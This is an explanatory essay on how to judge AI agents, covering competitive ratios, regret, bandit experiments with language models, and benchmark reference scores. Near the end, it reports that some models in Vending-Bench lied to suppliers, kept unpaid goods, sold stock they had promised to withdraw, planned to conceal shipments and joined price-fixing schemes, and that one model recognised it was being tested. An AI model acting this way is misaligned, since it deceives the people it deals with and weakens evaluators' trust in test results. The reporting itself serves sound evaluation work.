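The proof about skis works because a deterministic rule for that problem is just a choice of which day to buy them. A language model's policy has no such short description, and nobody can check its response to every possible input. Zhao and colleagues surveyed research published up to September 2026 on algorithms with predictions and found no proven guarantee that depends on a particular language model making good predictions.

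Tests can still show that a model's worst case is bad. Suppose the shop can rent a freezer for $100 a month or buy one for $1,000, and its agent decides each month. Every month, the evaluator tells the agent that the shop still needs the freezer. If the agent reliably buys in month 15, it will have spent $2,400, while buying at the start would have cost $1,000. Its competitive ratio is therefore at least 2.4.

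This test would give the exact ratio if the agent's choice depended only on the number of months. But a language model may also react to the owner's wording or to a remark about coffee, as the stock forecasts showed. Every new wording is another possible input, so further tests can raise the figure of 2.4 but not lower it.

Even when the optimum is too hard to compute, the evaluator can use any better solution to put a lower bound on the agent's ratio. If the agent plans a 600 km delivery route and the evaluator finds a 480 km one, the agent's ratio is at least 600/480 = 1.25, because the shortest route can't be longer than 480 km.

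Random tests are a poor way to find the worst inputs. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) points out that average scores can hide failures confined to small parts of the input space. If one input in 10,000 causes a disaster, 1,000 random tests have a 90 percent chance of missing it.

An adversarial search looks for inputs on which a rule does badly. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) uses language models to write programs that generate inputs, and tries to make the ratio of the rule's cost to the optimal cost as large as possible. *RAISE* (2026) describes a search that generates a set of candidate inputs, keeps the half on which the rule does worst, and produces the next set from those.

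Some evidence suggests that adversaries of this kind can be effective. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020) used adversarial training to learn a rule for ski rental, and the rule's purchase probabilities were almost the same as those of the proven optimum. But ski rental is a tiny problem, and a search over everything people might write to a shop's agent is far less likely to find the true worst case.

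A search for bad cases may find none because the search was weak. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) proposes that researchers who publish a new solver also report the hardest problems that a search with a fixed budget can find for it. The paper measures difficulty by the solver's effort, but the proposal also applies to competitive ratios. On one type of problem, the search did two to three times better than random sampling with the same budget.

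A fixed search budget makes two agents' results easier to compare, but it doesn't prove which agent is better in the worst case. If the search finds a ratio of 1.8 for agent X and 2.4 for agent Y, Y's true ratio is at least 2.4, but X's could be 5.

The owner can get a guarantee by placing a proven rule between the agent and the decision. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) describes a "clamp" that accepts any suggested purchase date but moves it into a safe range if it falls outside. For the freezer, with λ = 0.5, the range is month 5 to month 20. If the agent says "buy now", the software waits until month 5, and if the agent says "never buy", the software buys in month 20. The shop never pays more than 2.9 times the optimum, even if a dishonest supplier has manipulated the agent or the agent has misread the contract.

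Within the range, the shop still benefits from good advice. Suppose the agent correctly believes that the shop is equally likely to need the freezer for 6 months or 20 months. It suggests buying in month 7, which costs $1,100 on average. Kumar and colleagues' rule takes only one forecast. Given the average of 13 months, the shop would buy in month 5 under that rule and pay $1,400 either way.

The guarantee applies to the agent and clamp together, so it isn't evidence that the agent decides well. It also holds only if the agent can't bypass the clamp to buy a freezer. Ordinary safeguards, such as a spending limit or a human who approves large orders, may be useful, but Zhao and colleagues stress that they don't have a competitive ratio unless someone proves one.

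The guarantee also doesn't include the cost of asking the agent. If a forecast costs as much as a day's rent, a skier in a one-day season pays at least two days' rent instead of one, even if the forecast is perfect.

Guarantees for separate decisions don't always guarantee the combined result. If the shop rents three machines, the costs add up, and no decision affects the others, the total is still at most 2.9 times the optimum. But if the choice of freezer determines how much ice cream the shop can order, the separate guarantees no longer limit how far the shop's total result can be from the best possible one.

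### Humanity's First Exam

For most of what a language model does, no proven rule is available, and an evaluator can only observe how often the model fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture, including only those with no steam rising from them. Google released the test in November 2026. It has 544 questions in groups of four, each containing an original question and three close variants.

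The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Repetition alone explains part of this drop, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time on each independent try gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

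The result, which Kelly and colleagues call a measure of the "reliability floor", doesn't bound the worst case as a competitive ratio does, because a model can do worse on questions outside the test. A few repetitions can also miss rare failures. A model that gets a question wrong once in 100 tries will pass four tries in a row 96 percent of the time.

The choice of questions also makes the percentages hard to interpret. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had failed it at least once in four tries. The questions are therefore harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, so 85.8 percent probably underestimates how consistent the best models are on everyday questions. But the researchers didn't search for the worst questions for each of the 18 models, so a newer model may have weaknesses that the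 original five did not reveal.

Each of the 18 models failed at least one group of questions, so all of them would tie under the strictest worst-case standard. The percentages are more useful for choosing a model, just as the number of pages loaded is more useful than the competitive ratio for choosing a cache policy.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google has also started a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the leading models still fail. Each task they find will prove that a model can fail at it, but finding none would show only that the models' remaining failures are hard to find in three weeks.

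## Regret and other standards for agents that learn

Suppose the shop's agent orders from a bad supplier for a week, notices the late deliveries, and orders well for the rest of the year. Under a worst-case standard, its score can depend on that week alone. Regret adds up the agent's shortfall over a series of decisions, so an evaluator can see whether the agent is learning.

### Choosing the comparison

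After T rounds, an agent's regret against the best fixed action is

Regret(T) = max over actions a of (what a would have earned in all T rounds) − (what the agent earned)

Suppose supplier A delivers only on weekdays, supplier B delivers only at weekends, and each day's delivery earns $1. An agent that always orders from A earns $5 a week. Always ordering from B would have earned less, so the agent has zero regret against the best fixed action. An evaluator can also compare the agent with the best policy in a larger class, such as all rules that name one supplier for weekdays and one for weekends. The best of these rules earns $7 a week, so the agent's regret against it is $2 a week. An agent that followed this rule would have a regret of −$2 a week against the best fixed action.

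A stricter version, called dynamic regret, compares the agent with the best action in each round. When chance decides the outcomes, the agent would have to know them in advance to meet this standard.

Regret is sublinear if Regret(T)/T falls to zero or below as T grows. For example, a regret of √T is 10 after 100 rounds, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million. The total keeps rising, but the average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. Researchers call an agent with sublinear regret "no-regret", but it may still get little reward if the comparison policy is poor.

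### A bandit with two suppliers

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, and sees only the reward from the one it chose. Suppose an agent places a shop's orders with either supplier A, which delivers 60 percent of the time, or supplier B, which delivers 50 percent of the time, but doesn't know these rates. An order from B brings 0.1 fewer deliveries on average than an order from A, so the expected regret is 0.1 times the number of orders from B.

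A greedy agent tries each supplier once and from then on picks the one with the better record. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance that A fails its trial and B passes. A's record is then 0 percent, and B's can never fall that low, so the agent never orders from A again. This case alone adds about 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the average regret per order, or about 20 extra missed deliveries in 1,000 orders and 200 in 10,000, so the greedy agent's regret grows linearly with the number of orders.

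Choosing at random in 10 percent of rounds prevents this lock-in, but half of the random orders go to B, at a cost of 0.005 per order forever. The regret is still linear, though smaller. A better method, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + C × √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried this arm, and C is a constant, here 0.5. Suppose that after 11 orders A has failed its only trial and B has delivered 5 times out of 10. A's score is 0 + 0.77 = 0.77 and B's is 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the next order goes to A. An arm's bonus grows while the agent neglects it, so UCB never abandons an arm for good. Its regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of T.

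### When low regret and a good ratio conflict

Regret is usually the difference between the agent's result and that of the best fixed choice, while the competitive ratio divides the agent's result by that of the offline optimum, which may change its choice every round. An agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

Suppose the shop buys from wholesaler X and can switch to wholesaler Y or back for $2 each time. Each day one wholesaler charges $1 more than the other, and the agent sees the prices before it orders. In each period of 300 days, Y is cheaper for the first 100 days and X for the other 200. An agent that always stays with X pays $100 extra per period. No fixed choice does better, so the agent's regret is zero. But someone who knew the future would pay only $4 extra per period, by switching to Y and back, so the agent's competitive ratio is 25. Longer periods would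 make it higher.

To keep its ratio low, an agent has to switch to Y at some point, say on the fifth day. An adversary can then make X cheaper from the sixth day until the end of the period. The agent pays $4 for the first four days and $4 for switching twice, a total of $8, while staying with X would have cost $5. The regret is $3 whichever day the agent switches, and the adversary can do this in every period, so the regret is linear.

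This is a simplified version of an argument by Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2013), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*. They proved that for problems of this kind no algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee both sublinear regret and a competitive ratio that stays below a fixed limit. The conflict arises because regret compares the agent with a fixed choice while the competitive ratio compares it with a changing one, and because the two standards differ in whether the agent sees the costs before it acts. The conflict would remain if both standards were calculated as differences.

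A compromise is possible when the agent chooses a single number, such as how many servers to run. Andrew and colleagues give an algorithm whose competitive ratio is 1 + θ and whose regret is roughly T/θ, where θ is an adjustable setting. If θ grows slowly with T, the regret is sublinear and the ratio rises only slowly. According to *Beyond Online Balanced Descent* (2019), the impossibility also disappears if the costs are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at some minimum rate.

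The two standards can also recommend different rules for the same decision. When offers expire and arrive in random order, rejecting the first 37 percent has the best competitive ratio. In *Additively Competitive Secretaries*, Mahdian, Mao and colleagues (2026) scored such rules by how far they can fall short of the highest offer, on average, when all offers lie between 0 and 1. The 37 percent rule can fall short by 0.632, because if one offer is 1 and the many others are close to 0, it misses the high offer 63 percent of the time. Accepting the first offer above a minimum price that falls steadily from 1 to 0 limits the shortfall to 0.25. Using a different price curve and accepting only an offer that is the best so far lowers the limit to 0.190.

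But if the only offer is 0.01, a shop that lowers its price steadily accepts it only when it arrives in the last 1 percent of the time. The average shortfall is small, just under 0.01, but the shop earns on average only 1 percent of what it could have. A shop that wants the most money in total should judge by the shortfall.

Low regret over a year also doesn't rule out terrible days, especially while the agent is still experimenting. *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2025) studies an agent that faces the same kind of selling problem every day and must also do at least as well as a proven rule each day. If the agent sees only the offers up to the one it accepts, meeting that daily requirement with high probability can force its regret up to about T/log T, which is nearly linear, because learning what later offers are like would require rejecting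 offers that the proven rule accepts. If it sees all the offers at the end of each day, it can meet the requirement with high probability and keep its regret near √T, but it can't do both if the requirement must be met with certainty.

### Bandit tests of language models

In an early study, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose repeatedly between two options and showed it the losses of both after each round. Its regret appeared sublinear on most sequences of losses. When the better option alternated, GPT-4 spotted the pattern. It failed to keep its regret sublinear when the researchers added noise to the pattern, and when they always put the loss on the option it had given the higher probability. Standard algorithms have sublinear regret even when losses are chosen this second way.

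A finite experiment can only suggest that regret is sublinear, because sublinearity depends on what happens as the number of rounds, T, goes to infinity. Park and colleagues tested whether average regret fell in more than half of the rounds, and whether a curve fitted to total regret grew more slowly than T. In a 500-round experiment with random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as T^0.85, so doubling the number of rounds reduced the average by only about 10 percent. An agent with a regret of 10√T + 0.02T would pass both tests at 500 rounds, but its average regret would never fall below 0.02.

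Later studies used true bandit problems, in which the agent has to explore to learn anything. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one assistant within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. That they settled so early is stronger evidence of bad judgement than that they chose the worse assistant. The choice itself is weak evidence because, even after 25 trials of each, the worse assistant has the better record about one time in five.

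The options' names may also affect how a model explores. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models' prior associations bias their exploration. It also reports that the models with 8 billion parameters explored too little to be worth including in the main experiments.

Average regret can hide this kind of failure, so researchers also count suffix failures, runs where the agent never chooses the best arm again after a given round. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) treats giving up on the good arm after a few tries as a fundamental failure of exploration, and links it to linear regret. The greedy agent's expected regret grows linearly because each order adds the same amount, the fixed chance of giving up on A times the fixed loss per order.

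Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, found an extreme case in a small model, Llama-3.1 8B. In 18 of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.7, the model never chose the best arm in the second half of 500 rounds (a suffix failure). Its regret was 90, compared with 17.6 for UCB. Raising the temperature to 1.5 eliminated the suffix failures and reduced the regret to 34.6, but the model then chose too randomly to make full use of the best arm.

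Training can lower regret while making suffix failures more common. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on bandit problems, some of them to imitate UCB. The table shows results for the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, from 64 runs of 300 rounds on problems with five arms. The last column counts suffix failures, here runs that never chose the best arm from round 150 on.

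| | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Model trained on worked UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The model that was rewarded for matching UCB earned slightly more than UCB but had suffix failures in six runs, compared with three for UCB. That difference could easily be chance. The model's increase from no suffix failures before training to six afterward is more convincing.

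The model's written reasoning also suggests a cause. In 98 percent of cases, the reasoning included a formula like UCB's, but with ln(N + 1) in place of ln t. The bonus then depends only on how often the agent has tried that arm, so it doesn't grow while the agent neglects the arm. In the supplier example, A's score would stay at 0.42 after one failed trial, so the agent would never return to A as long as B kept delivering about half the time.

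Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains often came from better exploitation of the arms that already looked good. This is a reasonable strategy over 300 rounds, and a shop that will place only 300 orders might prefer it. Over a long enough run, UCB would overtake an agent that has abandoned the best arm, because UCB's average reward approaches that of the best arm. A low rate of suffix failures doesn't guarantee good performance either, since the untrained model had none and earned the least.

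### A reference planner as the standard

Regret needs a comparison policy, and a conversation has no obvious "best arm" to use as one. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote a planner for this purpose. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives a model a question with several possible meanings, one of which a simulated user has in mind. The model can ask up to five questions before it answers. It earns 1 for identifying the right meaning, with deductions for the tokens it writes and for faults such as unhelpful questions.

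Regret is the planner's score minus the model's. Normalised regret divides this by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. If the planner earns 0.9, the best immediate answer earns 0.5 and the model earns 0.7, the normalised regret is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A normalised regret of 0 means the model matched the planner, and a value above 1 means it would have done better to answer immediately.

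GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the right meaning almost equally often, in 79.3 and 79.5 percent of conversations. But Scout asked nearly twice as many questions. Its normalised regret was 0.97, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4.1, so by this standard its questions were barely worth asking. On product searches, Grok 4.1 Fast had a normalised regret of 2.0, so it would have done much better by recommending a product immediately.

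Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest normalised regret, 0.56, while GPT-4.1 narrowly had the lowest ordinary regret. Gemini therefore missed more than half of the planner's gain from asking questions. Some of that shortfall comes from missing information, because the planner works from the benchmark's list of possible meanings, which the model never sees. Ta and colleagues say that normalised regret is relative to their benchmark and does not measure the distance from the best possible conversation. It also depends on how heavily the benchmark penalises tokens. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74 percent of the time but scored −4.24, mostly because it wrote so much.

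### Bounded inductive rationality

To calculate regret, an evaluator has to know what the rejected options would have paid. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, this leads to absurd results. Option a₀ always pays 0.5, and a₁ pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses a₀. Here are three programs that face the offer repeatedly:

| | Earnings per round | Regret per round against the best fixed action |
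|---|---|---|
| Always a₀ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alternates between a₀ and a₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always a₁ | 0 | 0.50 |

The alternating program has the lowest regret but earns half as much as the program that always takes a₀. No program has sublinear regret here unless it can make random choices that the environment can't copy. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible to require rational agents to randomise, and propose a standard that uses only the rewards an agent actually receives.

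In each round, the agent makes a choice and estimates what it will earn. The agent's rivals are hypotheses, programs that recommend a choice and promise a reward. The set of hypotheses might be every program that runs within a certain time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, the average of its estimates minus its rewards is zero or less.
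- It covers every hypothesis in the set. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the total of rewards minus promises in those tests falls without limit.

Suppose in round t the agent can either bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, or take a sure amount x that varies from round to round. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x.

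Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits within the time limit, the tests pay 0.5 on average, and the hypothesis gains about 0.01 per test. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, or similar ones that promise 0.499 or 0.4999, so its estimates must rise to at least 0.5 in the limit. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. To do that, it must bet when x is below 0.5 and take the sure amount when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare. A hypothesis that promises 1 from every bet loses about 0.5 per test, so the agent may ignore it except for occasional further tests.

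This is the sensible policy that looked like a mistake when judged against a logically omniscient agent. The same reasoning applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The hypothesis "take a₀, which gives 0.5" is always correct, so the agent must eventually average a reward of at least 0.5, and only a₀ gives that much. The hypothesis "take a₁, which gives 1" yields a reward of 0 whenever the agent tests it. This reasoning does not use the rewards a₁ would have given in the other rounds.

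Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program can meet the standard by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it owns. The winner determines the agent's choice, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money, but a small allowance lets it bid again from time to time. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers.

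The standard also differs from regret when agents play against each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that minimise regret converge on defecting, while two boundedly rational inductive agents can learn to cooperate. But they can also settle on many other outcomes, so an evaluator can't use the standard to predict which one will occur.

The standard is also myopic, because it considers only the reward in the current round. An agent that meets it would learn to accept a discount today even if doing so raised the price of every later order.

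The standard applies only in the long run, so no finite test can refute it. An agent that took a₁ in its first million rounds and a₀ in every later round would satisfy it. A finite test also can't refute a claim that an agent's regret is sublinear, unless the developer also states a rate. An evaluator can, however, test a claim that the average regret after 1,000 orders is at most 30 deliveries.

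A shop owner could still turn the two requirements into a finite check. The agent would estimate the earnings from each of its next 200 orders, and the owner would compare the total of those estimates with what the shop received. If a simple rule predicted higher earnings than the agent did, the agent would have to follow it on 20 of those orders. If the agent overestimated badly, or ignored a rule that had earned at least what it predicted, the owner would have good reason to replace the agent, although it might have improved later.

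## Reference scores when nobody knows the best result

An owner who compares the shop's agent with a simple rule is using a reference score, a result that someone can obtain, in place of the unknown best result. People who build benchmarks do the same on a larger scale. Some design tasks whose best answer they know. Others run a strong solver, use the results of human contestants, or estimate what a good performance would be.

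### Tasks with a known optimum

*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a test environment from a known best policy. Researchers usually set a task first and then look for the best policy, which may be too hard to compute. With converse optimality, they first choose a policy and a value function, which gives the lowest total penalty achievable from each state. They then construct an environment in which both are optimal, and hide the answer from the agent.

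Suppose a shop is either stocked or empty each morning, and its agent either orders or waits. After an order the shop is stocked the next morning, and after waiting it is empty. Each day's costs count 10 percent less than those of the day before. The builder decides that the best policy should be to order only when the shop is empty, and that the lowest total cost should be $100 from a stocked shop and $110 from an empty one. The builder then needs daily costs that make this true. An order at $20, waiting in a stocked shop at $1 and waiting in an empty one at $15 (in lost sales) will do:

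| | Cost today | 0.9 × chosen value of the next state | Sum | Chosen value of this state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocked, wait | 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Stocked, order | 20 | 90 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Empty, order | 20 | 90 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Empty, wait | 15 | 99 | 114 | 110 | 4 |

The last column is the Bellman residual. The chosen policy is optimal if the residual is zero for every action it takes and never negative for any other action. An evaluator can check this row by row without searching through policies. Starting from an empty shop, an agent that never orders pays $150 in total, which the evaluator knows is exactly $40 more than the optimal policy pays.

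This example is small enough to solve by ordinary methods. Ouerdane and colleagues apply the method to simulated robot arms, vehicles and drones, with learning algorithms instead of language models. When a learner sees only part of the state, they define the optimum for an agent with the same observations. This avoids a fault of the same-model oracle in *R³-Bench*, which uses information the agent never had.

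But the builder has to adjust the environment until the chosen answer is correct, so the resulting task may not resemble any job that people need done. An agent's distance from the optimum on an artificial task is weak evidence of its distance from the optimum on real work.

A builder can also keep each task small enough to solve exactly. Xu, Wang and Meng (2026), in *AlgoWorlds*, generated 120 problems of ten kinds, such as planning a route on public transport or assigning jobs to vehicles. An exact algorithm solved each problem, and a second, independently written solver checked the answer. The agent has to collect the problem's data with tools, each of which uses part of a budget, and then submit one decision. Each problem appears with two different sets of tools, which makes 240 test environments.

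Claude Opus 4.8 made the optimal decision in 38.61 percent of cases, the highest share among the seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol was close behind with 38.19 percent. It gathered enough information to determine the optimum in 89.86 percent of its runs but chose the optimum in only 41.6 percent of those. Most of the other decisions were workable but not optimal. In one, the model chose a route that was faster than the optimal route but had much higher costs for changing lines, so its total cost was 63.3 percent higher.

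This is good evidence that the models combined facts badly and not only that they lacked them, because the evaluator knows what information each run contained. But the agents had tools only for looking up data and submitting a decision. An agent that could also write and run a program might do much better, since each problem is small enough for an exact algorithm to solve. The percentages also count a nearly optimal plan and a terrible one equally. Xu and colleagues therefore add a score that is 1 for the optimum and 0 for a mediocre decision chosen as a reference, with other workable decisions in between.

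### A solver with a time limit

For larger problems, an evaluator can use the best solution that a strong program finds in a fixed time as the reference. *FrontierOR* (2026) contains 180 planning problems from research papers in fields such as transport, energy and health care, each with five large test cases. A language model reads a description of each problem and writes a program to solve it. The reference is the best solution that Gurobi, a leading commercial optimiser, finds in one hour on one processor core. The model's program succeeds if its solution satisfies all the constraints, is at most 1 percent worse than Gurobi's, and takes no longer to find.

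Claude Fable 5 ranked first of twelve models, succeeding on 39 percent of the large cases. It would have succeeded on 60 percent without the speed requirement. The programs could call Gurobi themselves, so a model could match the reference without inventing a new method, but it had to work out the mathematical formulation from the description.

Gurobi often ran out of time too, so for 52.3 percent of the large cases, the reference is the best solution found so far, with no proof that it is optimal. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 46 percent. While it searches, Gurobi also calculates a bound that no solution can beat. In these unfinished cases, the median gap between the reference and the bound was 24.3 percent. With a gap of that size, if the reference costs $100, the optimum is between $75.70 and $100. A program that finds a plan for $101 counts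 as a success, though its plan may cost up to a third more than necessary, and a program that finds one for $80 gets no extra credit.

The results for the 50 hardest problems show the weakness of the reference. Fable 5 succeeded on 51 percent of them, a higher rate than on the full set, even though its share of good solutions fell from 60 to 53 percent. Gurobi used nearly all of its hour on most of these problems, so almost any program that found a good solution also beat its time. Three other models also had higher success rates on the hardest problems, but this doesn't mean they were better at solving them.

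Agents can also use the reference to improve. In a further experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol revised Fable 5's programs for the hard problems over up to 20 trials each, receiving a comparison of its solution with Gurobi's after each one. With the best of three methods for organising the revisions, success rose from 51 to 78 percent on cases that the agents hadn't practised on. Success on the practice cases was 98 percent, so testing only on those would have overestimated the programs.

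A limited solver can grade single decisions as well as finished plans. Nobody can compute the ideal move in most chess positions, but an engine with a fixed search limit can find a good one and score the alternatives. If it scores the position at 0.6 pawns after the engine's move and 0.2 pawns after the player's, the player has lost 0.4 pawns by this standard. A longer search may show that the player's move was better.

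Professional players depart from such an engine's choices more often when they move quickly, yet quick moves are associated with better performance. Experienced players may recognise good moves that the engine undervalues, or they may move quickly mainly when several moves are about equally good. Either way, a departure is not necessarily a mistake, so the engine is less useful for judging single moves than for finding patterns over many moves, such as the effects of fatigue and time pressure.

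### Human contestants

Where people already compete at a task, their results can serve as the reference. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 problems from contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese company. In one, contestants write a program that chooses delivery jobs from a long list and plans as short a route as possible for them. A contest typically attracts about 1,000 people and lasts either about four hours or one to two weeks. The true optimum cannot be found in practice, so each agent's score is based on where it would have ranked among the human contestants. A method like the Elo ratings in chess converts the rank into a number, usually between 0 and 3,500.

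In the 2025 tests, the best model in the main one-shot comparison, OpenAI's o3, averaged 1,044 over the 40 problems, below the human average of 1,260. But on AtCoder's overall contestant rating, o3 had 1,456, above the human average of 1,414. The rating gives extra weight to a contestant's best results because AtCoder wants to encourage risk-taking. Imajuku and colleagues recommend the plain average for AI systems, since a single outstanding result can inflate the rating. The models they tested are now well out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

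Because the old contests are over, the field of human contestants is fixed, and a strong new model doesn't lower the scores of other models. However, a rank omits the margin, so a narrow win counts as much as an easy one. A winning program may also be far from the optimum, since contestants often beat the winning score when they keep working on the problem after the contest.

### An estimate of a good result

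*Vending-Bench 2* has no exact solution and no human contestants, so its reference score is Andon Labs' calculated estimate of roughly $63,000 for a strong human strategy. The estimate assumes that the player sells the most profitable product that models found in early runs, buys it at half the suppliers' asking price, and takes about two months to work out how best to stock the machine. The player then makes about $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,200. Adding the $500 starting balance gives about $62,700, close to the published estimate.

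Each assumption could be wrong. If the player made only $150 a day, the total would be about $45,800.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Gemini's score is 26 percent of the $63,000, or 36 percent of the lower total. The choice of total doesn't change the order of the two models. However, Gemini's $970 lead may be due to luck, since Andon Labs gives a margin of plus or minus $1,074 for Astra's average alone.

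Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. According to 新智元, Andon Labs found that the model identified the situation as a test and recalled details from the paper about it, including how the simulation calculates sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Andon Labs attributes the low score only partly to this caution, since the model also haggled badly and paid 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods. A model that treats its suppliers as possibly fake may behave differently with real ones, so the result is uncertain evidence about how it would run a shop.

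The instructions tell the agent that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes what some models did to increase it. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier had refused to sell it for $1.00. The model told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should conceal duplicate shipments.

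Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The test is sensible, but it will miss lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

Some models misbehave further when they compete. In a version of the simulation with several agents at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model also broke 11 truces with other agents and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds.

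A model can score high without such conduct. By Andon Labs' definition, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than all the models described here as lying. But a lie can clearly make money in a single negotiation, and the bank balance includes that money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Ranking these models by money alone would put the predecessors first, though a shop owner may not prefer them. An owner who doesn't want an agent that lies could deduct something from the score for each lie, but would have to decide how much.

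### When a new reference changes the ranking

On a single task, a poor reference makes every agent look better or worse than it is, but leaves their order alone. The order can change when an evaluator averages over several tasks. Suppose the best known results on two tasks are 100 and 50, and the evaluator divides each agent's result by the best known one. Then someone finds a solution worth 100 on the second task:

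| | Result on task 1 | Result on task 2 | Average with references of 100 and 50 | Average with references of 100 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Agent B | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.525 |

The discovery moves A ahead of B, though neither agent has changed, because a higher reference makes each point on the second task count for less. With a reference of 50, B's 15-point lead on that task counts for 0.30, which outweighs A's lead of 0.20 on the first. With a reference of 100, B's lead counts for only 0.15. The two agents tie if the reference is 75.

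Reference scores change when someone finds a better solution. Players of TIS-100, a puzzle game about programming tiny processors, have spent a decade improving their solutions on a public leaderboard. In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 language models tried 55 of the puzzles without seeing the leaderboard. A program can do well by being fast, being short or using few processors. The models found 133 combinations of these that no earlier program had matched, and they broke three outright speed records. Within days, human players had improved on most of the models' programs. An evaluator who used the leaderboard as a reference would have had to revise it twice in a short time.

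One remedy is to fix the references in advance. The FrontierOR Challenge, a competition for AI agents that starts in January 2027, will do this. For problems about cost, a team's score is the reference cost divided by the team's cost, capped at 2. A team that beats the reference scores above 1, and the other teams' scores don't change. This prevents later reversals, but it also preserves any mistakes in the references. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a weak reference will inflate the scores on its problem.

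They also acknowledge that fixed costs can hide most of the difference between a good plan and a bad one. Suppose every team in a delivery problem must pay $1,000 for vans, and the reference plan spends another $100 on fuel. A team that spends $200 on fuel scores 1,100/1,200 = 0.92. If the vans were free, the same plan would score 100/200 = 0.50. Because the fixed cost narrows the gap between scores, the delivery problem affects the ranking less than the other problems do.

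A scale with two reference points, like the additional score in *AlgoWorlds*, removes this effect. If a poor plan that spends $300 on fuel scores 0 and the reference scores 1, the team's plan scores 0.50 whether or not the vans are free. But someone has to choose the poor plan, and that choice can also reverse a ranking. In the table above, a result of 0 scores 0 on both tasks. If a simple program can get 50 on the first task, the evaluator might make 50 the zero point for that task instead. With the original references, A then scores 0.6 on both tasks and B scores 0.2 and 0.9, so A leads on average by 0.60 to 0.55.

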